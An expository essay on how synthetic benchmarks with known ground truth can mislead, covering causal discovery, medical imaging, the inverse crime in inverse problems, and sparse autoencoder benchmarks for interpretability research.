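# How synthetic benchmarks misled causal discovery and other sciences, and what this means for validating interpretability methods

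## Testing a method on data whose answer is known

A synthetic benchmark tests an analysis method on artificial data for which researchers already know the correct answer. Such tests are common. Of the 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, 199 contained at least one simulation study (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017, *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*). Researchers in causal discovery, medical imaging, genomics and brain imaging later found that such tests had poorly predicted how methods behave on real data. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, now relies on similar tests and runs similar risks.

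Ground truth is the right answer to a test case, known because someone built it in or measured it independently. A simulator, or generator, is a program that produces artificial data from a stated model, together with the ground truth. Suppose a statistician wants to check a formula for estimating a drug's effect. She chooses a true effect, such as a five-point drop in blood pressure, and uses a simulator to generate readings for a thousand imaginary patients that include this effect plus random noise. She applies the formula to the readings, then repeats the process many times with new random numbers. The formula's bias is the average estimated drop minus five. She could not compute the bias with real patients because she would not know the drug's true effect.

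### Why real data lack an answer key

Causal discovery methods try to infer from a table of measurements which variables cause which. They output a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no cycles (a directed acyclic graph, or DAG). Observation alone often cannot determine the graph, because a chain in which A causes B and B causes C can produce the same pattern of correlations as the reversed chain. Experiments that set one variable and record the others would help, but they are mostly infeasible for a climate or an economy. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024), in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, reviewed 167 machine learning papers on causal discovery and found that researchers test their methods on a narrow range of real datasets, although many others are available. Of the papers that used real data, 35% used only one real dataset, a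 set of protein measurements from cells whose accepted graph is disputed and varies from study to study.

Living tissue poses a different problem, because a quantity can have a definite value that nobody can reliably measure. Photoacoustic imaging sends light into the body and records the sound waves that the tissue gives off. Researchers hope to use it to map how much oxygen the blood carries, since poorly oxygenated tumours tend to resist chemotherapy. Bench, Hauptmann and Cox (2020), in *Toward accurate quantitative photoacoustic imaging*, note that no reliable technique exists for measuring the true oxygen level inside a living body. A method can instead be tested on a phantom, an artificial object or image with known structure. Physical blood-flow phantoms tend to be plain tubes in a uniform background, so Bench and colleagues simulated their images. They took the shapes of blood vessels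 from scans of human lungs, placed them inside a three-layer model of skin, and assigned the oxygen levels at random.

Computed tomography (CT) has the same gap. *Development, validation, and simplification of a scanner-specific CT simulator* points out that patient images come with no quantitative ground truth. Digital phantoms provide it, with varying realism. The Shepp–Logan phantom represents a human head with ten overlapping ellipses. Researchers still use it frequently, according to *A Simple, Dynamic Geometric Phantom for MRI and CT Reconstruction Pipelines*.

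In genomics, single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each of many individual cells. A typical task is to group the cells into types, but the sequencing does not record each cell's type. *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues, 2023) mentions two ways of getting labels, physically sorting the cells beforehand and asking an expert to annotate them, and adds that a ground truth is often difficult or impossible to establish for experimental data. Many papers instead use labels computed by another program. *Crafted experiments to evaluate feature selection methods for single-cell RNA-seq data* objects that this can make the argument circular, because a method may score well by resembling the program that supplied the labels.

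### The inside of a neural network

A researcher can read every number in a neural network, change any of them and run the network again. She still lacks a correct description of what the numbers do because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

A language model given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" will probably continue with "Mary".

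**Activations** are the numbers that a network's components compute while it processes an input, with a long list of them for every word. They change with the input, whereas the weights, which are learned in training, stay fixed.

A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents. In the example, one feature might be "this name has occurred before". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers. If *h* is the activations and *φ* is the direction, the product *φ·h* roughly measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers look for directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

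A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from thousands of sentences, label each name as new or repeated, and train the probe to tell the two apart. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small network trained to approximate an activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions *φᵢ* from a large learned dictionary. The approximation is *h* ≈ Σ *αᵢφᵢ*, where nearly all the strengths *αᵢ* are zero for any given input. Training uses no labels, so the researcher interprets a direction afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. If they all contain a repeated name, she may call it the repeated-name feature.

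A **circuit** is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given behaviour. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for sentences like the one above. One component detects that a name occurs twice. A second signals that this name should be held back, and a third raises the score of every other name, so the answer is "Mary".

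Researchers usually test a proposed circuit causally, by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. But the many ways to disable a component give different results, and choosing between them requires networks whose true circuits are known. Gupta and colleagues write that no such knowledge exists for the models people care about, so no checking procedure can itself be checked on them. Unlike the blood-oxygen problem, the search for a circuit may also have more than one right answer. Barez and colleagues use the example of refusal, a model's declining to answer. Finding one direction that makes a model refuse more or less often does not rule out other structures that have the same effect.

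The wider field of explainable AI, which includes methods that mark the parts of an input behind a prediction, has the same problem. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note that different explanation techniques disagree and that no ground-truth explanations exist to show which are right. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, they constructed such explanations, tested nine widely used methods against them, and found significant limitations in the methods.

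Interpretability researchers also build testbeds, which are neural networks or sets of artificial activations constructed so that their internal mechanism is known. Some testbeds are networks with a planted algorithm, such as the small transformers of InterpBench. Others are sets of artificial activations, which a program generates by adding together directions the researcher chose, to test whether a sparse autoencoder can recover those directions. The third kind is the model organism, a language model that researchers train to have a known behaviour and then use to test methods meant to find it.

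### Two questions behind one score

To trust a method on a real target, we need to know whether it works when its assumptions hold and whether those assumptions hold for that target. A benchmark score is evidence about whether the method works under the conditions the simulator created, but readers often take it as evidence about the real target too.

In the blood-oxygen study, Bench and colleagues' estimates of the average oxygen level in the vessels differed from the truth by 4.4% on average across 40 simulated examples. This is good evidence that a neural network can correct for the way light spreads through tissue of the kind they simulated. It does not establish that real skin and a real detector behave like the simulated ones. Bench and colleagues note that the noise and the sensor of a real instrument may be imperfectly known, and they claim only that such networks have the potential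 to work in living tissue. *Deep learning estimation of proton stopping power with photon-counting computed tomography* similarly states that simulation solves the ground-truth problem but may create a problem of transferability to the clinic. A method transfers if its performance on test data holds on the real data for which it is meant.

An obvious remedy is to fit the simulator to real data. *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2018) tested how far that helps. Economists have many estimators (procedures for computing a programme's effect from data on participants and non-participants), and some had proposed using simulations to choose among them. One way is to take people who never joined the programme, label some of them as treated in a realistic pattern, and find the estimator that comes closest to the correct effect of zero. Another is to fit probability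 distributions to the real data and draw simulated people from them. Advani and colleagues applied both methods to a job-training programme that had assigned its places at random. They could therefore compute the programme's effect by comparing the average outcomes of the two groups, and use it to check how well each estimator really performed.

Judged by bias, the simulations picked estimators no better than a random choice would have, and often noticeably worse. In two of the three cases the simulated ranking ran against the true one, and in one case the estimator that came out on top was on average 30 to 37 times worse than the best available. The simulations did better on mean squared error, which adds two sources of error together:

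mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here the variance, the scatter of the estimates from sample to sample, made up most of the total error, and the simulations reproduced it fairly well. Even so, a simple bootstrap, which resamples the real data, did at least as well. Advani and colleagues also show in theory that a simulation is guaranteed to identify the better estimator only if it reproduces each estimator's bias and the order of their variances. A slightly wrong equation in the simulator can distort either. To get the bias right, whoever builds the simulator must already know much of what the estimator is meant to find out.

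This was one dataset and one kind of problem, so it does not show that fitted simulators fail in general. Many simulators are not fitted to any data. Of the 97 simulation studies Morris and colleagues examined that drew their data from a formula, 69 based none of the numbers in the formula on real data. This can be reasonable, since a statistician may want an extreme case to find where a method breaks, but it misleads readers who take an extreme or convenient case for a typical one. In *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025) argue that readers are likely to assume practical relevance unless told otherwise, and they distinguish relevance from realism. A simulator is realistic if it matches some real situation, but it is practically relevant only if its settings occur about as often as they do in the domain where the method will be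 used. A practitioner may therefore learn little about her own data from a realistic simulator modelled on a single convenient dataset.

According to Brouillard and colleagues, many synthetic datasets in causal discovery come from exactly the kind of model that the method under test fits, so the method's assumptions hold by design. Some developers acknowledge this problem. *Score matching through the roof* (2024) warns that there is "no strong reason to believe" that results on synthetic graphs mirror behaviour in real settings.

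Even a finding that a method works under stated conditions depends on who chose the conditions. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a prediction method that they expected to be no better than existing ones. In a preregistered comparison, it performed almost identically to the standard method they had derived it from. They then altered the simulator until some conditions favoured the new method, dropped the standard method from the comparison and reported only a favourable selection of results, which made the new method look superior. They argue that an honest researcher under pressure to publish can take the same steps without noticing, and that a reader of the finished paper could not tell.

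### Artifacts, and how to judge a suspected failure

A benchmark artifact is a regularity in the data that comes from how the benchmark was built and that a method can exploit without doing the intended task. In the best-known example, varsortability, variables in simulated causal graphs tend to have higher variance the later they come in the causal order. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) described it in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (2023) raises a similar concern, stating that a good benchmark must both offer a ground truth and resemble the data of interest. Synthetic data easily provide a ground truth, but artifacts make them less like the data of interest.

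Whether to call a regularity in simulated data an artifact is partly a judgement. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that any algorithm does well in some region of possible models, and that the special properties of that region can be described either as artifacts or as assumptions the algorithm needs. This seems right if we consider only the simulator, but the real data limit the choice. If they share the regularity, a method can legitimately rely on it. If they don't, the method's benchmark score will not transfer to them.

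Anyone who claims that a benchmark misled people has to establish what its makers built into it, what the method exploited, how someone found the fault, and whether real data confirmed it. Finding a regularity in the data is not enough, because the method may not have used it. Much better evidence is that the score collapses once someone removes the regularity, or that a crude rule that uses only the regularity scores just as well. How the fault was found also matters, since a check that worked in one field may work in another. Until someone has looked at real data, an artifact shows only that a high score has a second explanation, and the method might still work.

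Real data can supply that confirmation even when the complete answer is unknown. A causal graph predicts what happens when someone changes one variable, and an experiment can test that prediction even if nobody can verify every arrow in the graph. Brouillard and colleagues found that 89% of the causal discovery studies whose real dataset included such experiments did not use them to score the predictions. These experiments are easy to run in a neural network, because a researcher can alter any activation and watch the output. But different ways of disabling a component give different results, so she still has to decide which alteration is a fair test.

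## The inverse crime: data simulated from the method's own model

A method passes a simulated test most easily when the simulator uses the method's own equations. Researchers who study inverse problems named this fault the "inverse crime" in the early 1990s, and in their field a few lines of arithmetic show what such a test misses.

An inverse problem is the task of working out a cause from its measured effects. In the simplest case

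y = A x + noise

where *x* is the unknown, such as the density at each point inside a body, *y* is the list of measurements, and the matrix *A* describes how the unknown produces the measurements. Computing *y* from *x* is the forward problem, and a program that does so is a forward model. CT and photoacoustic imaging both require researchers to go the other way.

Many inverse problems are ill-posed, meaning a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change greatly when the data change slightly. According to *AdjointFlow* (Hanold, Boffi and colleagues, 2026), this instability usually arises because the physical process damps fine detail in the unknown. To recover that detail, a method has to amplify what is left of it, which also amplifies any errors in the data.

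*Statistical and Computational Inverse Problems* (Kaipio and Somersalo, 2005) uses the example of a heated rod whose ends stay at temperature zero. The rod's initial temperature is a sum of waves, and after a time *T* the height of the *n*th wave is exp(−(nπ)²T) times its initial height, in units that make the rod's length and conductivity equal to 1. At *T* = 0.01, the first wave has lost less than 10% of its height, while the tenth has shrunk by a factor of about 19,000. Recovering the initial temperature therefore requires multiplying the tenth wave by about 19,000, which also multiplies any measurement error that resembles it.

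### An example with two unknowns

Suppose an instrument takes two readings of two sources. Each reading picks up its own source at full strength and the other source at almost full strength. A researcher believes that the matrix is

A = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]]

and tests her method on the sources *x* = (1, 0). She computes the data with *A*, which gives (1, 0.99), then inverts them with *A* and gets exactly (1, 0).

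Now suppose the real instrument has an off-diagonal coefficient of 0.98. The same sources produce the data (1, 0.98), and inverting these with 0.99 gives about (1.50, −0.50). An error of about 1% in the model shifts each answer by about half a unit and makes one of them negative.

Adding and subtracting the two equations shows where the error comes from. If *c* is the off-diagonal coefficient, then

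y₁ + y₂ = (1 + c)(x₁ + x₂)

y₁ − y₂ = (1 − c)(x₁ − x₂)

To find the sum of the sources, she divides 1.98 by 1.99, which is nearly right. To find their difference, she divides 0.02 by 0.01 when she should divide it by 0.02, so she gets 2 instead of 1. Inversion can magnify a relative error in the data by at most the matrix's condition number, which here is 1.99/0.01 = 199. Kaipio and Somersalo give an example with 40 unknowns and a condition number of about 8.5 × 10²⁰. They inverted noise-free data from an exact formula and needed a scale from −1,000 to 2,000 to plot their estimate of a function that never exceeds 1.

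The researcher's own test could not reveal her mistake, because inverting a matrix undoes whatever that matrix did. The test would have returned (1, 0) with a coefficient of 0.98, 0.5 or almost anything else. Adding noise would have helped a little by showing her that her method magnifies small errors, since an error of −0.01 in the second reading also produces the data (1, 0.98). But a wrong coefficient gives the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the measurements does not average out its effect as it does with random errors.

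### The shared model and the shared grid

Colton and Kress called this kind of test an "inverse crime" in *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory*, a textbook first published in 1992. They wanted synthetic data to come from a forward solver with "no connection to the inverse solver", since otherwise the inversion would be trivial. Kaipio and Somersalo, who trace the term to a survey talk by Kress, use it for any feature of the numerical methods that makes a problem seem less ill-posed than it is. In their account, the underlying mistake is believing that the computational model is exact. In practice, the crime occurs when the simulation and the inversion share both a model and a discretisation.

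Discretisation means replacing something continuous with a finite list of numbers. Tissue varies from point to point, but a computer divides it into the cells of a grid and might treat each cell as uniform. This introduces an error even if the physical equations are perfect. *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a page from a university course, makes the error explicit by splitting the data into three parts:

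y = A x + m + e

Here *e* is measurement noise and *m* is the model discrepancy, the difference between what the true process produces and what *A* predicts. If the simulator uses *A* on the same grid, *m* is zero by construction. In real data it is never exactly zero, and Kaipio and Somersalo (2007) warn in *Statistical inverse problems* that neglecting the discretisation error alone can seriously damage a reconstruction. Tests of sparse autoencoders can also remove the discrepancy, if the artificial activations are built as exactly the sparse sums that the autoencoder assumes.

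A textbook chapter, *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, shows the effect on a blurred signal. A matrix blurs a signal of 64 numbers, and the inverse of the same matrix reconstructs it. The reconstruction looks perfect, but adding 1% noise makes it useless. The chapter then simulates the data differently, with no added noise, by widening the blur from 0.04 to 0.041 and computing it on a much finer grid. The original inverse matrix amplifies the small differences and spoils the reconstruction. Because the blur and the grid change together, the experiment doesn't show how much damage each does, but neither change would be noticeable in the blurred signal.

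A model mismatch does little harm if the inversion doesn't amplify it. A short program on the course page shows this unintentionally, since it was meant to show the harm a mismatch does. The program blurs a signal slightly and reconstructs it as though there had been no blur. The error is 0.0189 with the mismatch and 0.0191 without it. The reconstruction matrix is the identity, which leaves the data unchanged, so the mismatch stays too small to matter beside the noise. How misleading a same-model test is therefore depends on how unstable the problem is as well as how wrong the model is.

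### Wirgin's objection

In *The inverse crime* (2004), the physicist Armand Wirgin challenged the view that same-model tests are trivial. He asked what "no connection" between two solvers could mean, and whether researchers should always avoid the crime. He used a problem with one unknown and one measurement, where the algebra is easy to follow.

Suppose the measurement is *d* = *p* − *p*², where *p* is the unknown. If *p* is 0.3, then *d* is 0.21, but solving the same equation for *p* gives both 0.3 and 0.7. The same-model test therefore shows that one measurement cannot determine *p*. Wirgin's physical example is a flat mirror that reflects a wave of a single frequency. The reflection fits the mirror's true position and infinitely many others, spaced half a wavelength apart. A second frequency can resolve the ambiguity, because the true position fits both frequencies and the false ones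 generally shift. In this case, a researcher can use the same-model calculation to choose the next experiment.

Wirgin then considered using different solvers to generate and invert the data. If the data come from *p* − *p*² but the inversion assumes *d* = *p*, the only answer is 0.21, which is 30% too low. He concluded that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not follow Colton and Kress's advice. He also found it strange to dismiss recovering the right answer as "trivial", since that is the whole aim of solving an inverse problem.

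Testing a method on data simulated from its own model can be informative. Lionheart's 2003 review, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, treats such a test as the natural first check on a new program. Electrical impedance tomography (EIT) estimates the conductivity inside a body from voltages at electrodes on its surface. If a program cannot recover a conductivity from noise-free data that its own forward model produced, either the code is faulty or the case violates an assumption built into the method. *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* gives a similar reason for starting with simulated data: errors are hard to trace when a new program runs on real measurements. Passing the test shows that the code can invert its own forward model and that the problem is solvable in principle for the case tested.

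Wirgin's argument about accuracy is much weaker, because using a method is different from testing it. A researcher analysing real data should use the most accurate model available. But if reality follows *p* − *p*² and her method assumes *d* = *p*, her real answers will be 30% too low. A test with different solvers would reveal this error, which is its purpose, yet Wirgin counts the large error against the test. If she used the linear formula both to simulate the data and to invert it, she would find no error at all.

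### Methods that learn the model from examples

Many newer methods have no explicit matrix *A* and instead learn to map between unknowns and measurements from example pairs. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) simulated its training and test data with the same program, a standard implementation of the equations behind CT. The paper argues that this was not an inverse crime, because the solver used only the training pairs, never the program. It adds that in a real application, the same device might well produce both sets of data.

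That defence follows the wording of the definition, but the discrepancy *m* is still zero. A solver that learned *A* from simulated pairs has the same advantage on simulated test data as one that was given *A* directly. The point about a shared device is sound if the training data are measured. If they are simulated and the solver is then used on a real scanner, the two sets of data no longer come from the same source. According to the course page, the danger is greater for neural networks than for older methods, because a network can learn every simplification that its training and test data share.

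*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) offers a more careful defence. It compares loss functions, the measures of error that training tries to reduce, using training and test data simulated by the same process. The researchers conceded that this might count as an inverse crime. But their aim was only to find which loss function did better under equal conditions, and they expected the ranking to stay the same under a different forward model, even if every result got worse. They checked by varying the width of the blur in the test data, and the ranking held. They also noted that Colton and Kress themselves want the forward model to resemble the physical system as closely as possible.

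### Remedies

The most common remedy is to simulate the data on a finer grid than the one used for inversion. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026) estimates how easily fluid passes through each part of a porous material. In one dimension, it simulated the data on 1,000 cells and inverted them on 250. In two dimensions, it used 5,458 elements for the simulation and 3,386 for the inversion. The finer grid restores some of the discretisation error. Lionheart adds that the fine grid should not simply subdivide the coarse one, and that the inversion program should not be given the simulation's grid in advance. If an object's edge lies along cell boundaries that both grids share, the coarse grid can represent the edge exactly, which it could rarely do for a real object.

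A finer grid leaves the other shared assumptions in place. The porous-flow study used the same physical equations for the simulation and the inversion, and it drew the true material from the prior, the probability distribution the method assumes before it has any data. The test therefore shows how well the method works with a coarser grid when its other assumptions are correct. The two-source example has no grid, and only a simulation with a different coefficient could have exposed the error.

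A researcher can also make the simulator's physics different from the inversion model's, as *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* did with the width of the blur, but she then has to decide how different to make it. The course page recommends a simulator richer than the inversion model, with realistic detector effects and calibration errors. This is more useful than an arbitrary change, but the simulator can include only the errors she has thought of.

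Another approach is to estimate the discrepancy and allow for it in the inversion. Somersalo, in *Inverse Crimes, Model Discrepancy and Statistical Error Modeling*, does this for EIT, using an accurate model on a grid of 4,579 elements and a coarse one on 1,024. He draws 2,500 plausible conductivities from the prior, runs each through both models, and records the differences between the predicted voltages. He subtracts the average difference from the real data and adds the covariance of the differences (their spread, and how they vary together) to that of the measurement noise. The inversion then uses only the coarse model, but gives less weight to the data where that model tends to be wrong. Assuming more ordinary noise would not correct for the discrepancy in this way, because the differences do not average to zero and are strongly correlated between measurements.

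The same procedure works on the two-source example, with 0.98 as the accurate model and 0.99 as the faster, less accurate one. The two sources are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. With no measurement noise, the corrected inversion multiplies the difference between the readings by 50, whereas plain inversion multiplies it by 100. The correct answer in both rows below is (1, 0).

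| Data | Plain inversion | Corrected inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated with 0.99: (1, 0.99) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Real instrument, 0.98: (1, 0.98) | (1.50, −0.50) | (1.00, 0.00) |

The almost perfect result in the last row is partly luck. If the true coefficient were 0.97 and the accurate model used that value, the corrected inversion would give about (0.79, 0.19), and plain inversion about (2, −1). The ranking of the two methods is more revealing, because a same-model test would favour plain inversion, which does far worse on the real instrument. A researcher relying on that test would pick the wrong method. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* was therefore right to check whether its ranking held when the blur changed.

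Estimating the discrepancy requires an accurate model to compare with the simplified one. Somersalo acknowledges that a "pretty good" model stands in for reality, so an effect missing from both models remains uncorrected. Researchers have nevertheless used the approach for errors other than those caused by coarse grids. In *Modelling Errors in Electrical Impedance Tomography*, Nissinen used it to compensate for an unknown body shape and unknown electrical contact at the electrodes, and tested it on both experimental and simulated data.

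Measured data contain the real discrepancy, even if nobody has thought of it. Wirgin saw no risk of an inverse crime with real data, because nobody knows the exact model that produced them. This is true of raw measurements, but researchers in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) have since described "data crimes", in which earlier processing of measured data makes a method look better than it is. Measurements from a phantom also leave out some difficulties of a living body. In EIT, researchers can fill a tank with a uniform liquid and use the readings to calibrate the forward model, but they cannot do this with a patient. Lionheart suspected that in patients, errors in the electrode positions, the body's shape and the electrical contact might outweigh the signal from the conductivity inside. Although the more elaborate iterative methods could fit data from tanks, he thought they were probably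 not worth using on patients with individually attached electrodes until someone solved those problems.

Using real data does not prevent tuning either. Lionheart describes researchers who adjust a program's settings by trial and error until the image resembles an object they already know, and he compares such objects to a neural network's training set. He recommends blind trials for both simulated and experimental data, with the person running the reconstruction not knowing the right answer.

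## Sparse autoencoders tested on artificial activations

A sparse autoencoder also has to solve an inverse problem, working out which features produced a network's activations. When researchers test it on artificial activations, they usually generate those activations with an equation of the same form as the autoencoder's own.

### The shared formula

The recipe for artificial activations comes from the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A 100-dimensional space has at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents 3,200 features there, their directions must overlap, so each active feature slightly changes the apparent strength of others. This interference stays manageable if only a few features are active at once, which makes each activation vector a sparse sum of feature directions.

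Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations in exactly this way. The table shows their formula next to the one a sparse autoencoder fits.

| | Artificial data | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | h = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ | ĥ = Σ αⱼφⱼ |
| Directions | fᵢ, drawn at random and then fixed | φⱼ, learned in training |
| Strengths | bᵢcᵢ, where bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise | αⱼ, zero for most directions |
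| Training objective | none | minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ |

The first term of the objective penalises errors in reconstructing *h*, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. Some designs drop the second term and limit the number of active directions instead.

The test is therefore an inverse crime in form, but it is still far from trivial, because the autoencoder must learn the directions from the activations alone, without the known matrix that a researcher has when inverting one. It also computes the strengths in one step, by multiplying *h* by a learned matrix and setting small results to zero, which may not separate overlapping features. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an autoencoder can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. Otherwise, it may shrink or lose some features.

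### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average activation. With artificial data, researchers can also measure feature recovery by taking the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one. This is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

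The two measures can disagree. Suppose a true feature points along (1, 0), and the dictionary contains two directions at 45 degrees to it, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Equal amounts of both reproduce the feature exactly, yet each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it. This dictionary needs two active directions to represent the feature, while the correct one needs only one, so limiting the number of active directions should favour the correct dictionary.

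Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it does. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active directions. They compared four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction. Matryoshka requires the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, which encourages it to put general features first.

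When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 true features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to reach.

They then made some features much more common than others, as in real language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Feature frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all activations, so an autoencoder could explain much of the variance without recovering the rest.

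### Why failure counts for more than success

An autoencoder may fail on a language model because the model's activations are not sparse sums, or because the researcher chose the wrong dictionary size. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data rule out both explanations, so when three designs fail on these data, the cause is probably the designs or their training. Success on the artificial data is much less informative, because real activations may not resemble the artificial ones.

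Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) base their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, on this asymmetry. They call it a lower-bound test, arguing that an autoencoder that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the artificial task is easier than the real one in every way that matters. Korznikov and colleagues think their task is easier, because its features are independent and real features are often correlated. But they also packed the features very tightly. By the formula that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give for random directions, a typical feature in the 100-dimensional test has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, compared with less than 0.1 for ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions. A large language model may therefore be easier in this respect.

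TopK's near-perfect score partly answers this worry, because it shows that the equally common features could be recovered despite crowding. The lower scores of the other three designs therefore count against them. The long-tailed result is weaker evidence against those three, because no design came close to full recovery and a feature that appears once in 300,000 samples may need more data.

TopK also illustrates how little success on artificial data proves. On a real language model, its standard scores were not much better than those of versions with random, frozen parts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK recovered the artificial features well only because the data were simplified. They argue elsewhere that these scores cannot certify that an autoencoder has found true features. But the scores cannot show that it has missed them either, so their conclusion about TopK goes slightly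 too far.

### A larger and more realistic generator

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 are active at a time, and a few are far more common than the rest. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and features that share a parent exclude one another. Features also have weak random correlations in addition to the tree structure. The activations are still sums of fixed directions, plus a small constant.

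Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of only 4,096 directions, because they expect real autoencoders to have fewer directions than there are true features. The autoencoder therefore cannot match the generator exactly, and it scores better on its training objective when it blends several features into one direction. This makes the test more realistic, but a failure no longer occurs under ideal conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard the blending as the problem that better designs should solve.

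Their results reproduced several findings from language models:

- Matryoshka autoencoders had the best features despite poor reconstruction.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well.
- Allowing more active directions made the autoencoders miss fewer true features but raise more false alarms.
- Ordinary probes trained with labels detected features better than any autoencoder. On a score that combines missed features and false alarms, the probes averaged 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

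Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take these matches as proof that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. The matches are encouraging, especially since the main pattern held when the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees were changed. But the findings were already known when they built the benchmark, and nobody has yet used it to predict something new about a language model and then confirmed the prediction. The ranking did change when feature strengths varied widely. The oldest design, which uses the simple penalty λ Σ αⱼ, then had the best-aligned directions. Nobody knows how widely strengths vary in a real model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they do not know how to set such numbers.

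The ranking also depends on who trains the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and found TopK best and Matryoshka worst, with average similarities of 0.64 and 0.31 at 20 active directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first, in a comparison that did not include TopK. They measured alignment differently and gave Matryoshka an extra training term meant to keep its directions in use. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as confirming their own experiment and do not examine the disagreement.

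The benchmark's most useful result concerns Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick the direction that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to change how much the features overlapped. With more overlap, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed them better even as their features got worse, which suggests that they were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce their error. On a language model, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction, because discovering that the features had got worse required knowing the true features and controlling their overlap.

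### Using synthetic truth to check the metrics

Researchers usually compare autoencoders on language models with SAEBench, a suite of indirect tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used synthetic features to check three of these tests. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, built artificial versions of the tests, and compared each autoencoder's scores with how well its directions matched the true feature directions.

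**Sparse probing** trains a probe on the strengths of only a few learned directions. At its usual setting, the rank correlation between its scores and true alignment ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the type of concept.

**Targeted probe perturbation** deletes the directions that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the other classes remain recognisable. Its correlation was −0.03 at the usual setting of ten deleted directions.

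**Spurious correlation removal** starts with a probe that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender. It deletes the directions most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears. The metric's correlation was 0.65 with ten deleted directions but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

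These conclusions could depend on the generator. Chanin changed it in three ways and trained new autoencoders on each version. The table gives the rank correlations with true alignment at the usual settings. These correlations differ from those above because they include the perfect autoencoder and some deliberately broken ones.

| Test | Original generator | More varied strengths | Features half as common | Features 1.5 times as common |
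|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Each altered version had only five normally trained autoencoders, so the correlations are rough estimates. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions. Targeted probe perturbation looks nearly useless on the original generator but fairly good on the other three, so a researcher who had started with one of those three would have judged it more favorably.

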